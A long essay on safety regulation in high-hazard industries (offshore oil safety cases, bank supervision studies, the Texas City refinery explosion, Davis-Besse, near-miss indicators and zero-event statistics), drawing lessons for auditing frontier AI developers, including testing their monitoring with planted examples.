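After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required every offshore oil operator to write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator has to accept the case before the platform can operate. The operator therefore bears the burden of proof, and the regulator's review focuses on whether the operator's safety measures are adequate.

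Disasters are rare, so it is hard to establish whether safety cases prevent them. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), which includes case studies of pipelines and offshore oil, describes the effect of regulation on catastrophic risk as difficult to assess. It also notes that regulators tend to combine management rules with specific requirements for known dangers, and that they have to consider their own capacity to carry out audits and field inspections.

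A safety case can also fail completely. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The contractor, BAE Systems, left 40 percent of the hazards open. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without reading the contractor's reports. Only an expert could have judged the whole analysis, but anyone who read the reports could have asked about the open hazards.

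### Plans that companies can pass

Critics of management-based regulation argue that companies will write plans they can easily pass. Coglianese and Lazer give an example of why a company might avoid looking for problems at all. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to the company. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a danger to the public that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix, the company should expect to lose $100,000 and has a reason not to look.

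Even if the law requires a company to write a risk plan, the company can leave out the expensive danger. If an auditor has a 5 percent chance of noticing the omission, getting caught would have to cost the company more than $40 million before disclosing the danger became cheaper than omitting it. Auditors are probably least likely to notice missing hazards that only insiders understand, which are the ones management-based regulation relies on companies to find.

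Supporters reply that planning uncovers improvements that companies want to make anyway. Managers may never look for them because the search takes time and the likely savings are modest, but once the law forces them to search, they have good reason to act on what they find. About 80 percent of surveyed facilities in Massachusetts said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, although the law did not require them to. A facility could give that answer after completing only a small part of its plan, and the facilities were reporting on their own conduct. Still, together with Bennear's results, the survey suggests that mandatory planning leads some facilities to make changes beyond the paperwork.

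Each side is probably right about different hazards. A planning requirement may be enough where the company loses money from the problem, as with wasted chemicals or fires in its own plant. Where other people bear most of the harm and prevention is expensive, the regulator also has to judge whether the plan is adequate and enforce it. Coglianese and Nash describe a conference where many participants thought the most significant environmental improvements required large investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning rules alone would bring these about.

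Reviewing a plan before the company uses it can help, since a plan is easier to change than a finished process. Canada required advance approval of fish processors' plans, but the FDA did not, apparently because it lacked the staff.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI because AI systems vary widely and change quickly. They cite Bennear's study and the juice study as evidence that it can work, but add that good results are "never guaranteed". In both cases, regulators could count something closely related to the harm (pounds of chemicals or bacteria in juice). The severe risks that frontier AI developers describe in their safety frameworks are much harder to count, so more depends on whether an auditor can judge the plan itself.

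In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or outside auditor who had reviewed the company's plan beforehand might have asked for more testing at night. A regulator with many sites and few staff may not have the resources for advance review, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. An auditor could write its own list of hazards for each one before reading the developer's list.

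## What bank supervision shows about intensity and expertise

Judging whether a company's own risk plan is adequate requires understanding the business nearly as well as the company does. Bank supervisors are among the few officials who regularly attempt such judgments. A bank knows much more about its loans than outsiders can learn from its accounts, and depositors have little reason to investigate when the government insures their money. A bank's failure can also hurt people who never dealt with it. Local businesses may lose their source of credit, and a failing bank that sells assets in a hurry can lower the value of similar assets at other banks.

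Banks hold complex private information and could harm outsiders, so governments employ specialist examiners who return to the same banks year after year, and they assign dedicated teams to the largest. Frontier AI developers share both traits, so bank supervision is a closer comparison than restaurant inspections or audits of factory emissions.

### What examiners do and what they can demand

US banks send regulators financial reports every quarter. Examiners also visit, usually every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks. They read loan files, judge whether borrowers are likely to repay, and question managers. For many years they looked mainly at the loans a bank had already made. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes a shift in focus since the early 1990s towards how a bank manages future risks, including its risk models and internal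 controls.

A full examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners base it on six things, whose initials spell CAMELS: capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a change in interest rates. Supervisors keep the rating confidential, presumably because publishing a 5 could prompt depositors to withdraw their money at once. But a bad rating can still raise the price of the bank's deposit insurance and block a merger or a new branch.

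When examiners find a problem, they usually send the bank a confidential notice called a matter requiring attention, which describes the problem and sets a timetable. The bank writes a plan to fix the problem, and supervisors approve the plan and track progress. If the bank is slow, supervisors can escalate to public orders, fines, limits on growth or dividends, and the removal of senior managers. US officials escalate penalties against air polluters in a similar way, except that with banks the early stages are confidential.

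### When the supervisors left Little Rock

Savings and loan associations took deposits and mostly made home loans. In the early 1980s Congress allowed them to make riskier loans. Twelve regional offices supervised them, and in September 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Texans had lobbied for the move since the 1950s, and the official reason was that Dallas had better flights. Neither was related to the condition of the region's lenders, so *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) could treat the move as a natural experiment.

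The office moved within months and offered its staff little money to relocate. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief. Nearly all who stayed were clerical or junior staff. Only two, William Churchill and Charles Brooks, worked in the field. They divided the district along the Red River and shared responsibility for almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had at most three institutions.

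A separate group of government examiners checked the institutions' accounts. Fewer of them quit, but they could only look for breaches of technical rules and had no authority to judge what a loan was worth or to order changes. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft, examinations per institution fell by 28 percent in the year after the move, and most of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day. A federal order to cut staff slowed recruitment. In the 1984 fiscal year, trainees made up 43 percent of the district's examiners, compared with 22 percent nationwide.

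At the start of 1986, other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners to the region for six weeks. Many institutions then had their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous year, and officials sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered institutions in the district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, land and construction loans, and in subsidiaries that could enter businesses closed to the institutions. After the move, this share rose by an average of 3.3 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, depending on the statistical controls. By the end of 1985, the difference exceeded 7 points. By conservative measures, the capital of such institutions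 nationwide averaged less than 1 percent of assets in the mid-1980s, so losing a seventh of those extra investments would have wiped out a typical institution's capital.

Institutions in the district also grew 15 to 21 percent more than those in other districts. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets relative to the other districts, a decline the reported ratios did not show.

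There is good evidence that the increase in risky lending depended on supervision and was not just a result of the oil and property boom in Texas in these years. Institutions in Arkansas, where oil was a small part of the economy, also took on more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Leaving out Texas barely changed the result. Similar commercial banks in the same district answered to different supervisors and did not increase their risky lending.

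The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the 250 outside examiners arrived. Oil prices also collapsed in early 1986, so the examiners may not be the only cause.

To estimate how many failures the lost supervision caused, Kandrac and Schlusche worked out how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in other districts, then applied the result to the extra risk in this one. By this estimate, the lost supervision raised the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points; the failure rate outside the district was 26 percent. They put the additional failures at about 24 and the cost to the government's insurance fund at $5.4 billion.

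Both totals are rough. The main comparison covers about 170 federally chartered institutions in the district, and 5 percent of those is only 8 or 9. The figure of 24 seems to rest on the assumption that the 300 or so state-chartered institutions reacted in the same way. The cost per failure is $225 million, more than the average total assets of a federally chartered institution in the district at the end of 1982, so a few very large failures probably account for most of the total cost.

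Each failure in the district also cost the fund more, by 30 to 48 percent of the failed institution's assets. One reason was delay, since a year before they failed, institutions in the district were about three times as likely as failing institutions elsewhere to have less capital than the legal minimum. Too few institutions had failed before 1983 for a before-and-after comparison, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2017 version, so this part of the evidence depends more on statistical controls. But commercial bank failures in the district were not clearly more expensive than those elsewhere, which makes a purely regional explanation less likely.

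### More hours for similar banks

Losing nearly every supervisor is an extreme case, but Hirtle and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2020) examined smaller differences in supervisory attention. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises banks through twelve districts whose boundaries date from the 1910s. In 2014 the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. So a bank among the most important in one district could be minor in another.

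Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the largest few banks in each district received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Using data from 1991 to 2014, Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The closely supervised banks had earnings that were 40 percent less volatile. Their share of loans in serious arrears was about a quarter lower, though this difference was only weakly significant. The gaps were wider in recessions, when a bank failure does the most harm to others. The closely supervised banks did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

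A region's leading bank may have other advantages that the matching did not account for, such as more loyal customers. The study excluded the very largest US banks because they had no match, so the result may not hold for them. Hirtle and colleagues also could not tell what supervisors did with the extra hours.

### Strict and lenient examiners at the same bank

Two examiners can spend the same time at a bank and reach different conclusions. A 1994 US law let state and federal examiners take turns at state-chartered banks, mainly to spare the banks two examinations a year. The schedule was fixed in advance and did not depend on a bank's condition, so Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, could compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

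Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners were somewhat more likely to upgrade them. A typical bank's rating therefore worsened at a federal visit and partly recovered at the next state visit. The gap was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. After federal visits, banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital. Some of these changes began up to two quarters before the federal examiners were due, so banks seem to have prepared for the stricter examiners.

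Banks that federal examiners had rated much worse than state examiners had were more likely to end up in severe distress, which suggests that the gap in ratings was not just due to federal examiners being too harsh. States with lenient examiners also had more bank failures, but this is weaker evidence because state examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and a weak local economy also causes bank failures.

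### Headcount and skill

The Little Rock move does not separate the effect of having fewer supervisors from the effect of having less skilled ones, because the district lost staff and expertise at the same time and then hired trainees. Hirtle and colleagues measured hours but not quality. The most direct evidence on skill comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who examined why some states' examiners were more lenient than others.

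State examiners' ratings were closer to federal ones where the state spent a larger share of its supervision budget on training and where more examiners had over five years' experience. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the assets under supervision made a measurable difference. These are correlations across states, and a state that trains its examiners well may differ in other ways.

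Examiners were also stricter in states where more of them later moved to jobs in finance. Agarwal and colleagues treat these moves both as a sign of skill and as evidence that examiners don't go easy on future employers. This one measure can't establish both, because skilled examiners might attract job offers and still be slightly more lenient with the banks most likely to hire them.

The finding about headcount is consistent with what happened after the Little Rock move, because states presumably differed much less in their number of examiners than the district did before and after the resignations. Two field agents responsible for almost 500 institutions have no time to read the loan files, however skilled they are. Once a regulator has enough people to examine every bank properly, training and experience seem to matter more than hiring more people.

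Examiners gain some of the relevant skill by spending time at a particular bank and getting to know it. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. *The Effect of Off-Site Examination* (Shin) found that when examiners worked remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic, banks far from their supervisor's office took more risk than banks close to it. Yet the outsiders who arrived in 1986 knew nothing about the local institutions and still found a great deal wrong. Local knowledge probably helps most with subtle problems, and many of the problems were obvious after two years of neglect.

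An examiner at a frontier AI developer would have to follow work that few people understand. The banking evidence suggests spending on training and on keeping experienced staff before adding many more people. Evaluators placed inside an AI company could get to know it as bank examiners get to know a bank, but someone should compare their judgments with those of colleagues who know the company less well. State examiners' leniency in hard times suggests that people close to a company's troubles can become reluctant to add to them.

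### What strict supervision costs

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of every US commercial bank examination from 2000 to 2023. Ratings strongly predicted which banks would fail within a year. This slightly overstates supervisors' foresight, because they also decide when to close a bank, and a bad rating may be a step towards that decision. As failure approached, supervisors also made examinations more than twice as frequent and twice as long. Banks often corrected their published accounts straight after a visit, and these corrections could explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

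More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had received a public enforcement action first, compared with 35 percent of those that survived. Supervisors act against banks that are already in trouble, so this comparison can't show whether their actions helped.

To find out, Correia and colleagues used the fact that state and federal examiners take turns examining banks. When the 2008 financial crisis began, some banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. Supervisors were soon so busy that they concentrated on banks already marked as troubled. A strict rating early in the crisis therefore led to close attention for the rest of it.

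Banks that happened to get stricter supervision admitted more losses and paid smaller dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large increase given the sample's overall failure rate of 3.4 percent. When they did fail, they closed about a year sooner, and the insurance fund's losses were lower by around 9 percent of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 23 percent.

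Part of that saving may come from strict supervisors closing healthier banks. Suppose a lenient supervisor closes one bank, at a cost of $30 million. A strict supervisor closes the same bank at the same cost, and also closes a second bank that would have recovered, which costs another $10 million. The average cost per failure falls from $30 million to $20 million, but the total rises to $40 million. Correia and colleagues also point to real savings, since a bank that pays smaller dividends has more money left when it fails, and one that closes early has less time to gamble on a recovery.

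Strict supervision also reduced lending in every category. If a bank has to hold $8 of capital for every $100 it lends, and an examiner makes it admit a loss of $1 million, it can support $12.5 million less in loans unless it raises new capital. Some of the lost loans would have gone to borrowers who could never repay. But lending to businesses also fell, although such loans defaulted less often during the crisis. The strictly supervised banks also cut jobs and closed branches.

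Neither Hirtle and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues found slower loan growth. The most likely reason for the difference is the crisis, when banks had little spare capital and could not easily raise more. In *Bank Supervision*, a review of the research, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) conclude that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking but find less agreement about its cost. A supervisor can lower that cost by being strict early, when a bank can still raise capital or sell assets at a reasonable price.

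### Problems found and left open at Silicon Valley Bank

Good examiners achieve little if nobody makes the bank act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank had invested much of their money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision.

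When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021, examiners had found serious weaknesses in its planning for sudden withdrawals, yet they still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. They downgraded its management rating in August 2022, then spent about seven months preparing an informal agreement that was still unfinished when the bank failed. The bank's own models had shown too much interest-rate risk, and managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

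Barr's review reported that the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. It also described a cultural change, with supervisors feeling pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. More examiners might have written more findings, but Silicon Valley Bank had already left 31 unresolved. In the deterrence inequality, detection (d) was fairly high but the sanction (s) was too low, as it was for moderately dirty plants in Gujarat.

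The speed of the collapse made the delay worse. Correia and colleagues found that sudden withdrawals very rarely come before a closure, so supervisors usually have time to find a buyer for a failing bank. A process that takes months to escalate can work when loans go bad slowly, but it is dangerous when a company can go from apparently healthy to failed in two days. Supervisors then need automatic penalties for missed deadlines.

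### Smaller teams and easier ratings since 2025

Correia and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 the Fed had more than 2,300 examiners and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had over 3,000. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told staff that the supervision division at the Fed's headquarters would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Most of the Fed's examiners work for its regional banks, so this was not a 30 percent cut in examiners. The effect on supervision will depend partly on whether the most experienced people leave, as they did in Little Rock.

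Bowman also instructed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. That could reduce symbolic compliance if examiners use the saved time to examine those risks. But poor procedures can be a sign of trouble before losses appear.

The Fed changed its ratings for large banks in November 2025. It rates them on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A bank with a deficient rating in any one of these areas used to lose its "well managed" status, which it needs for some acquisitions and new activities. Under the new rule, a bank can keep that status with one deficient rating, unless the rating is the lowest possible. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company received a deficient rating for governance and controls seven months before the bank collapsed. Under the new rule, the company would not have lost its "well managed" status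 because of that rating alone.

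## Auditing against disasters too rare to count

Researchers could compare bank examiners' ratings with later failures because many banks have failed. Nobody can make that comparison for a disaster that has never happened, or that happens once in several decades across a whole industry. A company can run a dangerous operation for years without an accident, and its record will look the same as a safe company's.

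### What a clean record rules out

Suppose every firm in an industry has the same chance p of a disaster each year. The chance of getting through n firm-years without one is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a record becomes, and statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that would produce it only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives roughly

p = 3/n

If no disaster has occurred in n years, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly risk is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as n, in their case the number of operations, is above 30. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can say with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 3 percent.

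If six frontier AI developers all avoided disaster for ten years, they would have 60 clean firm-years, and the upper bound on each developer's risk would be 5 percent a year. The record would be even less help in telling smaller risks apart. If each developer's true risk were 1 percent a year, there would still be a 55 percent chance that all six would avoid disaster for the decade, compared with 74 percent if the risk were 0.5 percent. Someone who initially thought these two values equally likely should end the decade only 57 percent confident in the lower one.

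The upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire when a later decision relies on it. Suppose an old shutdown device has worked 3,000 times and a new one 100 times, both without a failure. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.1 and 3 percent, but the new device isn't necessarily 30 times as likely to fail. Its bound is higher because it has had fewer trials. The paper recommends combining the record with whatever else is known, which here might include laboratory tests of the device's parts, and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.

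Testing whether audits reduce the risk would take much longer. A standard formula gives the number of firm-years needed in each of two groups, one audited and one not:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If audits cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, n is about 4,665. With six firms, three in each group, the study would take about 1,550 years, and around 70 disasters would happen in that time. Even if audits cut the risk to 0.1 percent, the study would take about 350 years.

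### Counting something more common

The usual solution is to track a leading indicator, a frequent, measurable event or condition believed to precede a rare disaster. A chemical plant might count small leaks or overdue repairs. If each firm averaged ten of these events a year and audits halved that number, researchers studying six firms could detect the change in about a year and a half, as long as the events didn't come in clusters. With only one event per firm per year, they would need about 16 years.

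An indicator also has to be hard to manipulate. A plant can lower its leak count by fixing pipes or by not recording leaks, so a falling count may reflect better maintenance or worse reporting. A rising count may only reflect better reporting. Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants made them comply better with the rules on reporting their own problems, but had little or no direct effect on safety.

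Even an accurate count of minor incidents is useful only if they share causes with the disaster. Corroded pipes can cause both small leaks and large explosions, but sprained ankles usually have other causes.

Finally, there should be evidence that the indicator predicts disasters. This is the hardest condition to meet because it requires data on many disasters. Researchers can pool data from many sites over decades, or check the indicator against moderately serious accidents and assume that the worst ones have similar causes. Neither is possible yet for a catastrophe caused by an AI model, so the choice of indicators has to rest mainly on an argument about causes.

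### Minor injuries and major accidents

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that became famous among safety managers. He wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers concluded that reducing the minor accidents at the bottom would reduce the major ones in proportion.

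A fall in minor accidents predicts a fall in major ones only if both have the same causes. Heinrich's ratio was about accidents of the same kind, such as many falls from the same ladder, but companies often apply it to every injury on a site. A refinery might have 100 minor injuries a year, 90 from slips, tools and vehicles and 10 from leaks. If better boots and handrails halve the first group while neglected maintenance doubles the second, total injuries fall by 35 percent even though the danger of an explosion has grown.

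### BP's refinery at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that made ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and the high-level alarm didn't go off. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it. The vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

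The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, a federal agency, spent two years investigating the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. According to its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP's executives judged safety mainly by the rate of personal injuries, which BP calculated by counting a death the same as any other injury. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their best injury rate ever, in a year when accidents there killed three workers. Senior executives considered intervening at the refinery but did not, because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

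Measures more closely related to explosions were getting worse. Leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge, and operators had not reported it. The same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, only two of which led to a safety investigation. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees shortly before the explosion found an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts".

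Pay may have contributed. The refinery completed 95 percent of its process safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79 percent in 2004. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, as opposed to slips and falls. The manager responsible said the rate had fallen since BP stopped counting it towards bonuses in 2003. Counting it again would probably have raised the rate, though a bonus also gives people a reason to mark unfinished tasks as complete. The CSB found that staff at Texas City already had a habit of ticking off steps they had not taken.

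### What the auditors and inspectors had seen

Auditors from other BP sites had examined the refinery's process safety in 2001 and 2004. Each audit lasted a week and looked mainly at management systems rather than daily practice. Neither produced a finding about the unit that later exploded. But the CSB concluded that BP's auditors had identified many of the weaknesses behind the disaster. In 2004, for example, they noted that the refinery lacked engineering calculations for many of its relief valves, a gap it had known about for roughly ten years. As at Silicon Valley Bank, the main problem was a failure to act on what examiners had found.

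On the CSB's recommendation, BP also appointed an outside panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker to review all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. It criticized BP's reliance on internal auditors and found that audits mainly checked whether the required systems existed, without establishing whether they made the refineries safer. The same findings recurred in successive audits, which suggested that managers were fixing individual faults without fixing their causes. Senior managers also missed bad news because each level of management combined the refineries' figures before passing them up.

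Government inspectors made a similar mistake. OSHA carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The agency concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. Johnson and colleagues estimated that choosing sites by expected injuries is a good way to prevent injuries, but it can direct inspectors away from plants with few injuries and a risk of explosion. After the disaster, OSHA found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million, then a record.

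Hindsight makes these warnings look more decisive than they were. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, but only one of them had exploded. Suppose 10 of 1,000 refineries will have a disaster next year, and leaks are increasing at 9 of those 10 and at 297 (30 percent) of the other 990. A refinery with increasing leaks then has a 2.9 percent chance of a disaster, compared with 0.14 percent for one without. That twentyfold difference is a very good reason to inspect, but 97 percent of the warnings would be false alarms. An investigator who studied only the 10 disasters would see the warning in 9 of them and might think the disasters had been predictable.

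### The API's four tiers

The Baker panel recommended that BP work with other companies, unions and the government to agree on indicators of process safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts events into four tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or above a large threshold amount | The explosion at Texas City |
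| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, or above a smaller threshold | A leak that causes a minor burn |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stop short of Tier 2 | Liquid above the safe limit in a tower |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management | Overdue inspections and repairs |

The API's standard treats the lower tiers as more "leading" because they come earlier in the chain of events. The CSB uses the word in a similar way and classes near misses as lagging indicators, since something has already gone wrong. But a near miss can still be a leading indicator of a later disaster.

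The standard gives Tiers 1 and 2 precise definitions so that companies can publish and compare their figures. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for internal use, and each site chooses measures that suit its own equipment. An auditor therefore faces a trade-off between Tier 1 events, which are hard to hide but rare, and Tier 4 measures, which give plenty of data but depend on the company's own definitions and records. For example, a refinery can meet a target for overdue repairs by extending the deadlines.

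An auditor can reduce this problem by measuring some Tier 3 events independently. At Texas City, the refinery's computers had stored the liquid levels from earlier startups, so an auditor could have discovered that the tower had been overfilled without anyone admitting it.

AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that by 2025 the recipients of the CSB's 26 Texas City recommendations had satisfied the agency on all but one. That figure resembles a Tier 4 measure, and we can't calculate from it how much safer refineries have become.

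### Evidence from nuclear plants

Serious nuclear accidents are rare, but operators and regulators record many smaller events. Researchers have used these records to study what makes plants safer. But the number of recorded violations depends partly on how many get noticed. If undetected problems cause accidents, a plant whose inspector misses problems may have fewer recorded violations and more accidents.

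Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, addressed this using data from more than 1,000 inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His models estimate how often plants broke the rules, how much inspectors differed in their ability to detect violations, and how many violations persisted from one inspection to the next. He could then relate abnormal events at a plant to both the recorded violations and those inspectors had probably missed. An auditor's count of violations needs a similar correction for missed violations before anyone uses it as an indicator.

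A nuclear plant's distance from its regulator also seems to affect safety. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that US plants farther from the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had more safety incidents and staff with less emergency training, even though the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant. This resembles the evidence that banks took more risk when their supervisors were far away.

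Around 2000, electricity reform led utilities to sell about half of US reactors to companies that sold power at market prices instead of regulated ones. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a difference-in-differences design and found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. Fires and unplanned power changes became less frequent, and workers received less radiation, although the individual estimates were imprecise.

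The finding has not held up well. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Since two unusual years can decide whether an effect appears even for shutdowns, which are fairly common, a direct study of meltdowns would have almost no chance of detecting one.

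The indicators may also be an imperfect measure of the risk of a meltdown. In a summary of the research, Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because a reactor that shuts down earns nothing. Owners have less reason to prevent a meltdown than to prevent shutdowns, since the law limits their liability for a catastrophe. Better maintenance may reduce both risks, but an owner could also reduce shutdowns by keeping a reactor running when it ought to stop. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, and that the result probably depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants.

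### Good scores at Davis-Besse

In 2000 the NRC introduced an oversight system that combines inspections with performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Two years later the system missed one of the most dangerous problems in the history of American nuclear power.

On March 5, 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the top of the reactor vessel (NRC (2002)). Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum (2016)) points out that on the same day that April, the NRC announced that it rated Davis-Besse among the country's best-performing plants and reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.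 Lochbaum was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency.

The corrosion had gone on for years without causing the kinds of failure the indicators counted. The NRC had considered this danger in 1993 and, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, agreed with the industry that severe corrosion was unlikely because plants would notice a leak first. Good scores on other measures could not show that this assumption was wrong. The case resembles a risk plan that omits a hazard.

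More direct evidence was available in 2000, when the NRC's resident inspector was shown a photograph of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC's assessments of the plant had failed to include information the agency already had. An auditor should therefore look for physical signs of trouble even when the indicators are good, and ask which hazards the indicators could not detect.

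### Near misses in aviation

Near misses are attractive indicators because they often share nearly all their causes with a disaster. But a company can also learn from a near miss, which then helps to prevent an accident. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in a 2016 paper, *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

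A count of near misses is therefore an ambiguous measure of safety. An airline that has ten and fixes the causes may be safer than one that has five and ignores them. If most airlines fix the causes, researchers may even find that near misses predict fewer accidents. An auditor should check what a company did after each event, especially the ones that seemed harmless. Operators at Texas City had overfilled the tower many times without disaster, which probably made the practice seem normal.

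### What an auditor can test

When disasters are too rare for auditors to estimate their frequency, auditors can still test the barriers meant to prevent them. Suppose a release can happen only if a gauge, an alarm and a shutoff valve all fail together, and each fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system would take about 3 million trouble-free trials, while showing that one barrier fails no more than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 trouble-free trials of that barrier.

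The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the barriers fail independently. If poor maintenance leaves all three broken together on one occasion in 1,000, the true risk is about 1,000 times the calculated risk. Before the startup at Texas City, managers knew that the tower's level gauge, its sight glass (a window for checking the level) and a pressure valve were not working properly. So an auditor should also look for anything that could disable several barriers at once, such as a budget cut, a shared power supply or a manager who approves every exception.

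An auditor of a frontier AI developer could use the same approach. It could plant 300 examples of forbidden activity and count how many the developer's monitoring catches, or time how long staff take to shut down a model in a drill. It could check whether known security flaws are still open after their deadlines, and whether reports of AI incidents led to repairs. If the monitoring caught all 300 examples, the auditor could estimate that it misses at most about 1 percent of activity of that kind. The estimate would not apply to kinds of attack nobody had thought to plant.

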